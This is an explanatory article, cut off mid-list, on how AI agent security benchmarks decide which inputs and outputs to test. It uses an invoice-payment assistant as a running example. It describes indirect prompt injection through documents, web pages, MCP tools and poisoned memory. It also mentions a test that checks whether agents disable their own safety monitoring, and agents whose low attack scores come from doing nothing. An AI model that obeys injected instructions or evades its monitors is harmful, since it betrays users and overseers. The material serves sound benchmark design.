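# Which inputs and outputs count in security benchmarks for AI agents

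## What an agent security benchmark tests and what it controls

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can take actions such as sending an email, running code or moving money, as well as answer questions. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. A security benchmark is a set of test cases, each containing an attempt to make the agent act against its user's interests, together with a rule for deciding whether the attempt worked. Developers use the scores to compare models and to judge whether a defence is worth installing.

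What a benchmark score means depends on the benchmark's input scope and output scope. The input scope is the kinds of data reaching the agent that the tests include, and the output scope is the kinds of agent behaviour that the benchmark observes and scores. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It lists four classes of input and four of output, then limits standardised tests to external inputs that are controllable and reproducible. Following an agent through one job shows which inputs this limit includes and excludes.

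### The agent loop

Take an office assistant whose user types: "Please pay the October invoice from our paper supplier." The assistant can open files, query the supplier's online service, make payments from the firm's account and keep notes for itself. A run goes roughly like this:

1. **Instruction.** The program around the model, usually called the harness, assembles one long text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and any notes loaded from memory.
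2. **Model call.** The model receives this text and produces more text, here a short plan and a request to open the invoice.
3. **Tool call.** The model cannot open anything itself. The harness picks out the request and runs the tool.
4. **Result.** The harness adds the contents of the invoice to the text.
5. **Next call.** The model receives the longer text and asks for the supplier's current bank details. Once those arrive, it requests the payment.
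6. **Memory write.** The agent saves a note with the supplier's account number, which the harness will load next month, and replies to the user.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reduces the agent's cycle to planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state. The agent repeats this cycle until it meets the goal, runs out of budget or refuses.

The invoice might also reach the model through retrieval. When a firm has more documents than fit into the model's input, a retriever converts the query into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), searches an index for passages with nearby vectors, and adds those passages to the input.

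*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied one of several forms of agent memory, plain-text files, in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The harness loads some of these files at the start of every session, while others enter the agent's input only if it decides to open them. Either way, text the agent wrote in one session can be part of its input weeks later.

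Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. The MCP overview distinguishes the host (the application that contains the model), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server (which offers tools and data). In the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first requests the server's list of tools, which gives their names, descriptions and expected parameters. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result that the client passes to the model. Clients should also pass on tool errors so that the model can correct itself and retry. Text from the server therefore reaches the model through tool descriptions, results and error messages. Under the specification, clients should distrust a server's annotations about how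 its tools behave unless they trust the server.

The same version removed sessions from the protocol. For a server that has to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends returning an identifier that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. The identifier is an example of runtime-generated input, which is data that the agent's own run produces and feeds back to it. The assistant's note about the account number is a more dangerous example.

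### Why any text can act as an instruction

Everything in this loop ends up in one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the resulting weakness with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which mark the typed text as data that the database engine will never execute. A language model has no equivalent marking and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In the post's example, a candidate applying through a recruitment system that scores CVs hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

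This attack is called prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the agent and places instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also describes the weakness this way, explaining that current agents generally combine a developer's trusted instructions and the task data into a single input.

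Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside data, or put markers around the data. David C accepts that such measures reduce the risk, but he doubts that they will ever remove it the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection. He may be too pessimistic, but the weakness exists today, so a tester can't assume that a channel into the agent is harmless just because its designer labelled it "data".

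The channels do differ in who can write to them, and the outputs differ in what harm they reveal:

| Part of the invoice run | Where an attacker could write, or where harm would show |
|---|---|
| Input: the user's request | A malicious user types the attack, or an honest one pastes it in from elsewhere |
| Input: the retrieved invoice | Whoever sends the document can add instructions, visible or hidden |
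| Input: bank details from the supplier's service | The attacker needs control of the service, or of a field in it that outsiders can fill in |
| Input: the note recalled from memory | The attacker needs to have planted text before this session |
| Output: the reply | Leaked account data, or a false assurance that the supplier has its money |
| Output: the plan | A step that the user never asked for, such as listing other accounts |
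| Output: the memory write | The attacker's account number, saved as the supplier's |
| Output: the payment call | Money going to the attacker |

An invoice with a false account number but no instructions is ordinary fraud, and it might fool a human clerk too. It falls outside the definition of prompt injection, so whether a benchmark should count it is a decision about the benchmark's scope.

A benchmark can easily give the attacker control over more text than a real outsider would have. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for turning ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, faces this problem with AppWorld, a simulated set of nine consumer apps. The agent fetches every AppWorld response with the user's access token, so much of the text that looks external was generated by the service or written by the user. A tester who puts attacks into arbitrary responses would therefore be testing the agent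 against an attacker with powers that outsiders lack. In the invoice run, a stranger can plausibly write the body of the invoice but not the balance that the bank reports.

An agent's memory is also hard to tamper with from outside, but malicious text that gets into it can do lasting damage. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to use untrusted outside content to make either coding agent overwrite its own memory files. Once they had planted the text in those files themselves, it could steer the current session and later ones. They did not study how the text gets there, but they mention that it can easily arrive when people copy shared configuration files from public repositories and adopt every instruction in them.

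### The parts of a test case

The system under test is the part of the set-up whose security the benchmark measures, and everything else is the test environment. For the invoice assistant, the system under test might be the model alone, or the model with its harness, its memory and a rule that holds back large payments. The mock bank and the mock supplier belong to the environment. This boundary can change the result, because a permission check may block a bad payment that the model requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, therefore says that security claims should include the versions of the model and harness, the permissions and the exact trust boundary.

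The other parts are easiest to see in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that later researchers have reused heavily. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each has a state, meaning stored data such as emails, files and transactions, with placeholders where attack text can go. A user task is the legitimate job, and an injection task is the attacker's goal. In banking, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each of the 16 banking user tasks with each of the 9 injection tasks gives 144 test cases, and doing the same in all four environments gives 629 in total.

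The environment also has to make both the user's goal and the attacker's goal achievable. In one example from *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework that runs agents against real tools, the user wants a summary of some emails and the attacker wants banking data. Before the agent starts, the framework creates the files and messages that each goal requires. Without the banking data, the attack would fail no matter how secure the agent was.

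A success criterion then converts the run into a verdict. Debenedetti and colleagues use ordinary code that inspects the state of the environment after the run. They decided against a second language model as judge, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. In the notation of Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, the verdict $y(c)$ for test case $c$ is 1 if the attack met the criterion and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate (ASR) over a set of cases $C$ is the average:

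$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} y(c)$$

Identical runs can give different attack success rates depending on the criterion for success. For the invoice, a strict criterion might require a payment of the right amount to the attacker's account, while a looser one would count any payment that the user did not ask for.

An agent can also have a low ASR because it does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence on AgentDojo, reports an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. In the transcripts, the agent had often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete, so the experimenters switched to a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act. Bounite and Iklassov found something similar on Agent Security Bench. For the agent whose ASR fell most under one defensive prompt, 69% of the attacks that the prompt stopped ended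 with the agent calling no tool, which the benchmark scores as a failed attack.

For this reason, AgentDojo reports two figures besides the ASR. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly without adversarial side effects. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a defence called PIGuard reduced the ASR of a fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from below 10% to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

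The number of attempts also matters because a model's output varies from run to run. CAISI took five injection tasks with an average ASR of 57% and repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average to 80%. The model dates from October 2024, so these rates are out of date, but an attacker who can send a new invoice every week still gets many attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a separate metric for repeated attempts, Success@N, which is the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

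### Controllable, reproducible and traceable inputs

Suppose the tester wants to repeat the invoice test next month on a different model. The comparison is fair only if both models face the same attack, so the tester has to know which inputs will stay the same. An input is controllable if the tester can set its content before or during the run. It is reproducible if the tester can present it again, unchanged, in a later run. It is traceable if a record exists of its source and content, even if no one can present it again.

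An invoice that the tester writes and stores in a mock mailbox has all three properties. If the assistant instead looks up the bank details on the supplier's real website while the harness logs every page, those pages are traceable, because the tester can show afterwards exactly what the agent received. But the tester did not set their content and cannot make the website serve them again.

Research on web agents, most of it about ability rather than security, shows how quickly live pages change. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists geographic location, time of execution and temporary server changes among the factors that confound comparisons between runs. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that the underlying data can change enough to make the benchmark's reference answer wrong. An earlier study cited in *WebForge* (2026) found that 12% of sampled web tasks had expired within a year.

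If the tester saves the supplier's page and serves the copy to every later agent, the input becomes reproducible, even though a stranger wrote it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) stores the pages that agents cite in their answers, so that the grader can check each claim against the page as it stood at the time. *Emergence WebVoyager* points out that agents given saved copies can no longer explore freely, since links to unsaved pages lead nowhere. The tester can also insert an attack into the copy, which makes the input controllable too.

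A tester can also control an input without making it reproducible. If the tester plays the supplier in a live chat, improvises each message and keeps no transcript, they control the input completely but cannot repeat it or show what it was.

Reproducible inputs do not guarantee reproducible results. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same agent with the same task can reach markedly different conclusions, because small early differences compound. The paper discusses agents that do security work, but the point also applies to tests of an agent's own security. When an agent's outputs become its later inputs, those inputs can also differ between runs. If the assistant words its note differently on the second run, next month's session starts from different text, although the tester changed nothing.

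Whether a recalled note has all three properties therefore depends on how it was written. It has them if the tester plants it, as Gadgil and colleagues did. The tester can instead let the agent write its own note in an earlier session, which is closer to real use but leaves the wording to the agent. Planting a poisoned note tests its effect on the agent, but not whether an attacker could have got it written.

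## How draft standards and taxonomies define inputs and outputs

The rule that limits standardised tests to controllable, reproducible inputs comes from an Internet-Draft, a type of document that anyone can submit and that has little formal standing. Han and three colleagues at the telecoms company China Mobile dated the draft 5 July 2026 and addressed it to the IETF's Benchmarking Methodology Working Group. It expires on 6 January 2027 unless they update it. In its standard notice, the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as "work in progress".

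The China Mobile draft by Han and colleagues was still at version 00 in late August. They also prepared slides for the IETF's July 2026 meeting, but there is no public sign that the working group has adopted the draft or replied to it. The group may find that part of the draft falls outside its remit. Its charter, in IETF's *Benchmarking Methodology (bmwg)*, says the group does not set acceptance criteria or performance requirements, because the demands on a technology vary between deployments. The draft converts an agent's results into a score out of 100 and requires the operator to take the agent offline if it scores below 60. The input and output rules don't depend on that threshold, so they could stay if the threshold were removed.

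### What counts as part of the agent

Han and colleagues include almost the whole installation in the system under test. They sort its components into four dimensions of security and define 55 metrics across them:

| Dimension | Components under test | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Model-native security | The base model, its fine-tuned version and the module that handles images and other media | 10 |
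| Interaction security | The user's input screen, retrieval engine, MCP gateway, interface to other agents and parser for outside content | 14 |
| Operational security | Session context, long-term memory, task planner and the controller that runs the reasoning loop | 9 |
| Basic security | Tool engine, code sandbox, API channels, permission control, third-party plugins, operating system and storage database | 22 |

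For the invoice assistant, this boundary would leave little outside the agent except the user, the bank and the supplier. It also makes it hard to say which inputs are external, because the retrieval engine and the memory store count as parts of the agent.

### Four classes of input and four of output

In the draft's definition, the input scope is all external data that can flow into the agent and change its internal logic. Han and colleagues divide this data into four classes. For each class, they also define at least one test in which the tester supplies the dangerous content:

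| Input class | Examples in the draft | How a test controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Text, images, malicious prompts, concealed payloads | The tester writes a five-round dialogue that gradually coaxes the agent into leaking a password |
| Knowledge base | Retrieved documents, samples from a vector database, imported material | The tester hides instructions in a document, imports it and runs a search |
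| Third-party | Results from MCP tools, messages from other agents, API responses | The tester deploys a malicious MCP service whose declared function is fake |
| Runtime-derived | Recalled memory, the previous round's output, values that one tool passes to another | The tester alters an upstream tool's output, or plants an instruction in memory during one session and triggers it in the next |

The list of inputs does not include web pages, although they presumably count as third-party data. In the draft's test for indirect injection, the tester builds a web page with instructions hidden in its comments or in transparent text and has the agent read it.

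At least one metric fits the pattern badly. To measure what the draft calls autonomous iteration security, the tester lets the agent rewrite its own prompts and code, then checks after 100 iterations whether it has disabled its safety monitoring or produced jailbreak prompts. The tester sets the starting point, but the agent then writes much of its own input, so a second run could go quite differently.

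The four classes of output are:

- user-facing outputs, such as replies, generated media, leaked private information and deceptive content
- memory outputs, meaning fragments that the agent saves to its long-term store and contaminated context that persists across sessions
- decisions, such as subtasks, plans and instructions designed to get around security constraints
- system-level outputs, including tool parameters, system commands, file operations, API requests, generated code and messages to other agents

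Memory therefore appears on both sides, like the assistant's note about the supplier's account.

The draft limits outputs less strictly than inputs. Evaluations cover whether the content is secure, the behaviour complies with the rules and the agent's permissions are reasonable, with a focus on actions that could damage systems, leak data or harm the business. The draft does not require that testers be able to observe an output, which could be a problem when the output is a plan, if a commercial agent keeps its reasoning hidden.

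Every metric is a pass rate:

$$\text{metric value} = \frac{\text{number of test cases passed}}{\text{total number of test cases}}$$

A case counts as a failure if the agent doesn't respond in time, so the pass rate and the attack success rate don't always add up to 100%. If 10 out of 100 attacks succeed and the agent times out in another 10 cases, the pass rate is 80% and the attack success rate is 10%.

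### What the wording leaves open

Standardised evaluations use only "controllable, reproducible external inputs" and leave out "random data streams from external networks that are untraceable and non-reproducible".

The word "external" is ambiguous. Han and colleagues list recalled memory and the previous round's output under external data, though both come from inside the system under test. They may mean external to the model or to the current step, in which case the limit allows a recalled note if the tester can set it and repeat it. If they mean external to the system under test, the limit excludes all the runtime-derived inputs that the definition has just included. The first, broader meaning seems more likely, since the tester edits the agent's memory database by hand in one of the draft's tests.

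It is less clear whether data that is traceable but not reproducible, such as logged pages from the supplier's live website, is allowed. The word "only" rules it out, but the explicit exclusion does not, because it applies to streams that are both untraceable and non-reproducible. Grammatically, "only" probably settles the question. But that reading makes the word "untraceable" redundant, and a tester who wants to use logged live pages could reasonably argue that the word must have a purpose.

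### Reasons for the limit

Han and colleagues do not explain the limit or say how to decide whether an input is controllable. The closest they come to a reason is their aim of comparing and rating agents, since the comparisons and ratings would mean little if each agent faced different attacks.

Section 8.1 of the draft's security considerations requires an evaluation to cover the whole chain of perception, reasoning, tool execution and memory, and classes anything less as incomplete. According to the section, a defence that checks only incoming data misses a backdoor that the agent reads from its own memory, and one that checks only outgoing actions lets injections and poisoned documents reach the model. This supports a broad input scope and the reading that includes runtime-derived inputs.

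Section 8.2 bans working exploits from test payloads and permits only "desensitized, manually synthesized simulated attack samples", which pushes testers towards writing their own inputs. The rule is meant to keep tests from harming production systems, not to make them reproducible. It is hard to reconcile with the draft's own method for simulated attacks, which recommends evolutionary search, where a program repeatedly varies its attacks and keeps the best ones. The program, not the tester, writes those payloads, although a tester could save one and replay it unchanged.

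The limit probably also reflects the habits of the working group. RFC 2544, a 1999 document on testing routers and switches, describes laboratory tests in which a device sends frames (units of network data) of set sizes through the equipment. Throughput is the highest rate at which no frames are lost. RFC 6815, from 2012, restricts these methods to isolated test environments, because traffic meant to overload a device would disrupt other users on a live network. Laboratory results can still be hard to repeat, and *Multiple Loss Ratio Search* (Konstantynowicz and Polak, 2025) proposes an alternative to RFC 2544's throughput measurement, partly to make results more repeatable and comparable for networking software that runs on ordinary hardware.

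The analogy with routers is limited because an agent's choices of which pages to open and which tools to call determine what it reads next. In a router throughput test, the tester can decide on every frame in advance, regardless of what the router does with earlier ones. When testing an agent, the tester can fix the contents of the mailbox, but not which messages the agent will open or in what order.

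### The draft's two case studies

Han and colleagues tested their framework on two agents but seem not to have applied the limit very carefully. They ran OpenClaw, an agent that can use tools and run commands on the local machine, with a commercial Qwen-3.5 model and with a locally hosted Qwen3-32b model. For the indirect injection test, the agent crawled "external web pages containing implicit instructions" and scored 66.7 out of 100. The draft does not state who hosted the pages, how many there were or whether anyone saved them. The inputs meet the limit if the testers wrote and hosted the pages themselves, but not if they found them on the open web and kept no copies.

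The draft also doesn't make clear which system its scores describe. In one task that contained a wrong link to a paper, the commercial model detected the error and stopped, while the local model continued and saved a false summary. The draft gives a single score of zero for both. It also miscalculates the score for the model-native dimension as 25, even though both metrics in that dimension scored zero and had equal weights. Correcting the score to zero would lower OpenClaw's overall score from 15.53 to about 9.8, but the agent would still be in the high-risk category.

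The other agent, Hermes, is a gateway with long-term memory, tools and code execution. It scored zero for indirect injection and 100 for both memory poisoning and a malicious MCP service. The gap may reflect a real difference between channels, or the attacks through memory and MCP may just have been weaker. It's hard to tell without the payloads or the number of cases.

Han and colleagues applied 38 of their 55 metrics to Hermes but only 16 to OpenClaw, and they weighted the dimensions differently. The two overall scores therefore aren't comparable, even with controlled inputs, and Hermes's score of 57.3 doesn't show that it is safer than OpenClaw. The draft recommends publishing the evaluation target, environment and boundaries alongside any score, which would have helped here.

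### Where other drafts put the boundary

A day after the China Mobile draft, the same working group received one about agents that configure and repair networks. Contreras (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Agents in Network Operations*, draws a narrower boundary around the system under test. It ends at the interfaces where prompts and network measurements come in and where commands go out. Network controllers, inventories and monitoring systems belong to the test environment. (The same section first lists a reference network, controllers included, among the parts of the system under test, so the draft needs tidying.)

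Where the boundary lies changes how a tester would describe the same fault. If a database that the agent consults contains a false entry, Contreras's boundary makes that entry an input from the environment, which the tester can set. The China Mobile boundary may place the database inside the agent, and the false entry would then be a fault within the system under test.

Contreras asks for deterministic and reproducible tasks, repeated runs and a record of any state the agent keeps between runs. The tester can then add controlled disturbances, such as noisy measurements, conflicting instructions or delayed data. The draft's security section so far reads "To be completed," and these disturbances are classed as a test of robustness, although an attacker might supply similar inputs.

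*Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a June draft from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), treats the agent as part of the environment. The system under test is a product that protects agents, such as a filter between an agent and its tools. If the model refuses an attack without help from the product, the tester records the refusal separately and gives the product no credit.

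AMTSO groups attacks into five vectors: direct input, content that the agent reads, the supply chain of tools and extensions, outbound actions, and memory or spread between agents. Outbound actions, such as sending a customer's data to an attacker, are outputs, so the list mixes inputs and outputs, which the China Mobile draft keeps separate. The mix is deliberate, because AMTSO's vectors describe both how an attack reaches the agent and where the harm occurs.

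The AMTSO guidelines are clearer than the China Mobile draft about data that nobody can reproduce. AMTSO wants test environments to be safe, controlled and reproducible, and it tells testers to host fake websites and services themselves or isolate them from the public. It accepts that some scenarios will not repeat, so it asks for recordings and detailed logs. When an agent reads web resources outside the tester's control, the tester should give details of them where possible, along with statistics on how consistent the results were. A logged live page can therefore stay in the test if readers can see what it was. This seems like the better rule for evaluating a single product, but it is less useful for comparing products that encountered different pages.

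AMTSO also supplies a validity check, under which a test case normally counts only if the attack can do its damage when the security product is absent or switched off. An attack whose server has gone offline would fail this check, and so might one that a newer model refuses. Where feasible, testers should repeat the check after the main run in case something has changed. The check shows that an attack still works but not that the tester controls it, and a test needs both.

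For attacks through memory, the tester should confirm that the malicious text gets written to memory and that it later takes effect, so planting the text by hand is not enough. AMTSO expects such tests to depend heavily on the environment and suggests that they may be better as supplementary tests until its members agree on a common baseline.

### Classifying attacks by source or by channel

A benchmark can classify an attack by where it began or by the channel through which it reached the agent. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, label the origin. Their benchmark consists of 1,000 completed agent runs, and it tests whether language models can tell the safe runs from the unsafe ones and diagnose what went wrong. Every unsafe run has one of four families of risk source:

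- user input, meaning malicious requests and direct prompt injection
- environmental observation, which covers indirect prompt injection and plain misinformation
- external entities, meaning injected tool descriptions, malicious tools and corrupted tool results
- internal failures, such as hallucination or flawed reasoning

ATBench's list covers more than inputs, because it includes internal failures. It also includes misinformation, even when nobody intended harm. An invoice with a false account number and no hidden instructions would therefore belong in ATBench, although it isn't prompt injection.

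Memory has no category of its own. Li and colleagues' annotators choose the earliest factor that made the run unsafe. If a web page plants a false note that misleads the agent several turns later, they would label the web page as the source. In the China Mobile draft, the recalled note would be a runtime-derived input. Both descriptions are accurate, but two benchmarks that use them could report the same attack under different headings, and a reader might conclude that one benchmark doesn't test memory.

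Identifying the source is difficult even with the whole run available. GPT-5.4, which is no longer a leading model, chose the correct one of eight subcategories in 33.6% of the unsafe runs. AgentDoG, a specialised guard model, had the best result, at 46.8%. The automatic process that generated the runs also made mistakes. Li and colleagues had people review the full dataset, and the reviewers corrected 165 detailed labels for source, type of failure and harm across 129 unsafe runs.

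*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead labels the channel and, separately, the effect. It assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker controls only some untrusted content in the agent's workspace, so the user's messages are not among the channels. The nine channels are session memory, knowledge retrieval, command execution, file access, network access, messages from other agents, delegation to subagents, MCP services and skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load). The five effects are information disclosure, unauthorised access, data tampering, system destruction and resource exhaustion.

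An effect has to be a direct technical consequence of what the agent did. If the agent overwrites a configuration file and a service later crashes, the effect is data tampering, and the crash counts as a downstream consequence. Kuang and colleagues ran 450 cases, ten for each of the 45 combinations of entry point and effect, on nine combinations of model and harness.

The choice of entry points affects the benchmark's overall attack success rate. Attacks through MCP services succeeded in 61.78% of runs, compared with 37.46% across all entry points. If the benchmark had left out MCP services, the overall rate would have been about 34%.

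### Agreement on the categories

Such labels are only useful if different people apply them the same way. Kuang and colleagues tested this with 20 volunteers who had backgrounds in security or agent development. Without seeing the intended labels, the volunteers classified six scenarios by entry point and five by effect. The most common answer matched the intended label for all 11 scenarios.

The measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa ($\kappa$), which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

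$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of pairs of participants who gave the same answer, averaged over the scenarios. $P_e$ is the share of pairs that would be expected to agree if everyone answered at random, with each label coming up as often as it did in the real answers. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

In the effect scenario with the least agreement, 15 of the 20 participants chose the same label. If the other five all chose one alternative, 115 of the 190 possible pairs agreed, or about 61%. The same calculation gives an average of roughly 79% across all five effect scenarios. If participants used the five labels about equally, chance agreement would be near 20%, so $\kappa$ would be about $(0.79 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20) \approx 0.74$, close to the 0.723 that Kuang and colleagues report. For entry points,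 $\kappa$ was 0.904, and at least 18 of the 20 participants chose the same label in each scenario.

These values are high, but they apply to scenarios that Kuang and colleagues picked as representative. Each of the six scenarios had one intended answer, so at least three of the nine entry points were never the right answer. Participants had the most trouble distinguishing the entry points that involve communication and delegation between agents, and only 75% reported that no entry point was obviously missing. A harder test would use attacks that cross several channels, such as a web page that an MCP service fetches and the agent later recalls from memory.

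## The argument for fixing the inputs

Suppose a firm tests two invoice assistants on live supplier websites, assistant A in March and assistant B in April. Attacks succeed against A in 30% of cases and against B in 35%, so the firm buys A. But attackers may simply have written better injections in April. The two agents met different content, so the measured difference is a sum:

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{true difference} + \text{effect of the content} + \text{chance}$$

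Running more cases shrinks only the last term. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, a small benchmark for prompt injection, give the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of an attack success rate $p$ over $n$ cases as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the difference between two agents with rates near 30% and 400 cases each, that becomes:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{400}} \approx 0.032$$

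or about 3.2 percentage points. Now suppose that A and B are equally secure and that April's content added 5 points to B's rate. With 400 cases each, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and a careful analyst would call the result inconclusive. With 4,000 cases each, the standard error falls to about 1 point and the same gap is nearly five standard errors. The analyst would now be almost certain that A is safer, and would still be wrong.

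*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents in general. Live search results and tool responses vary between runs, so a bad outcome alone can't show that the model was at fault. A fair comparison of models therefore needs fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions. Giving every agent the same tools isn't enough. The benchmark BFCL V4, the paper's example, standardises the tools for searching and fetching pages, but the pages those tools return can still differ.

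*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which tests agents' ability to find information, replaced live web search with a fixed collection of documents that people had checked, because scores from live search depended on the quality of both the agent and its search engine. In a security test, a bad search engine could make an assistant look more secure by finding fewer poisoned pages, regardless of how the assistant's model would have handled them.

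Testing both agents on the same cases also reduces chance error. If both face the same 400 attacks, some attacks will be strong against both and some weak against both, and this shared variation cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other. If the agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.2 to 2.3 points, the same reduction as doubling the number of cases.

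### Agents choose what they read

Two agents with the same mailbox may still read different messages. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains that this undermines ordinary test design, in which testers specify inputs in advance so that they can select what to test, trace behaviour to a test condition and argue that the conditions resemble real use. If an agent retrieves different things when the tester changes a condition, the tester cannot easily separate the effect of the input from the effect of the condition.

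For example, a tester might want to know whether the invoice assistant is easier to hijack when the payment is large. For large payments, the assistant checks the supplier on two extra websites, one of which carries an attack. If the attack success rate rises, the tester can't tell whether the size of the payment made the model more compliant or just led it to more pages.

"The same conditions" can therefore mean the same text or the same rules. In a fixed-transcript test, the tester writes in advance the exact text shown to the agent. The text might be a log in which the assistant has already opened the poisoned invoice, and the tester scores what the model does next. In a fixed-environment test, the tester fixes the rules that turn the agent's actions into observations:

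$$o_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $o_{t+1}$ is the text the agent receives next. The function $f$ is the same for every agent, but the text an agent receives depends on its actions.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes offline from online environments. Its offline example, Mind2Web, shows an agent saved web pages and compares each predicted action with what a person did, while its online example, WebArena, runs working websites that respond to the agent. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also considers whether a model's actions change what happens later, but counts an evaluation as environment-based only if the influence extends beyond a single test instance. A mock mailbox that the tester resets after every case might not meet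 that criterion, but it would still be a fixed environment as the term is used here.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a fixed environment of 10 simulated websites and 1,800 tasks. Each task has a seed, a number that determines how the program sets up the site. The sites behave identically "given the same agent actions", but a second run can still differ because the model samples its words at random or its provider changes the service.

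The choice between the two designs can reverse a comparison. If an attack can work only when the agent reads it, then:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{read})$$

| Hypothetical agent | Opens the poisoned invoice | Obeys it after opening | ASR in a fixed environment | ASR in a fixed transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

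B looks slightly safer in the fixed environment but is much worse in the fixed transcript, where every agent has already opened the invoice. A firm choosing an assistant probably cares more about the fixed-environment figure, since it includes the agent's caution. A developer deciding whether the model needs more training would learn more from the fixed transcript. B's caution also offers little protection on tasks that require opening every invoice.

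The table assumes that an agent reacts to a prepared log as it would to its own history. This may be false, because the log might contain a plan that the agent would never have written. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn conversations, offers some evidence, although it doesn't test security. On the same 200 test cases, the pass rate was 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to the agent and 35.0% when the experimenters replayed user messages from an earlier run. The difference is only three cases, though more cases may have changed in opposite directions. When the experimenters used templates to state the user's information, the pass rate rose to 43.5%, because the templates removed the simulated user's omissions and rewordings. The wording of a fixed input may therefore affect results more than fixing the input does.

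### What a controlled input makes measurable

Alpay and Alpay describe each case in AgentSecBench as five inputs:

$$x = (s, u, r, t, \pi)$$

The system policy $s$ and the user's instruction $u$ are trusted. The attacker can write to the retrieved content $r$ and the tool output $t$. The execution policy $\pi$ states which records and actions this user's request permits. Including $\pi$ lets the benchmark treat the same email as a violation under one policy and as ordinary work under another.

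Every attacked case has a benign twin with the same request and permitted content but without the attack. Let $V$ be 1 if the output contains a forbidden string and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ pairs, the adversarial advantage is:

$$\widehat{\text{Adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[V(\text{attacked case}_i) - V(\text{benign twin}_i)\right]$$

The subtraction removes violations that would have happened without an attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for longer agent tasks, also runs each task with and without the attack. A tester can't build such a pair from a live page, because the page might differ in other ways by the second run.

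AgentSecBench has three kinds of test. In the first, a document's footer contains an instruction to print a marker. In the second, the context includes a different customer's record with a secret string in it. In the third, a tool's output names a forbidden action. Since the testers chose each string, they can check whether a defence removed it before the text reached the model. Alpay and Alpay call this channel closure. It distinguishes a defence that blocks the attack from one that leaves it in place and relies on the model to ignore it.

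The experiments covered 576 cases on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. With no defence, 37.5% of attacks succeeded. Wrapping untrusted text in markers and telling the model to treat it as data closed no channels, and 43.8% of attacks succeeded. The increase of 3 attacks out of 48 could easily be chance. A filter for suspicious lines closed 54.2% of the channels and reduced the attack success rate to 4.2%. No forbidden string appeared in any benign twin, so the advantage equalled the attack success rate throughout.

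These averages hide large differences between attacks. Without a defence, the document attack failed in all 16 attempts, while the tool attack worked in 15 of 16. The document test therefore couldn't show that any defence helped, even though the testers fully controlled its inputs. The models are also tiny by current standards, and each case is a fixed transcript with a short answer, so the rates are weak evidence about deployed agents and less useful than the pairing and the closure check.

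Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, instead follow information through a run. They describe the run as a sequence of steps, each with a tool, its arguments and its result. A source is a tool whose result may contain an attacker's text, such as a web search. A sink is a tool that can do harm, such as sending an email. The question is whether content from a source influenced a sink, which can happen in three ways:

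- The content itself reaches the sink, perhaps reworded. A hidden instruction on a web page makes a research agent include a patient's details in a memo.
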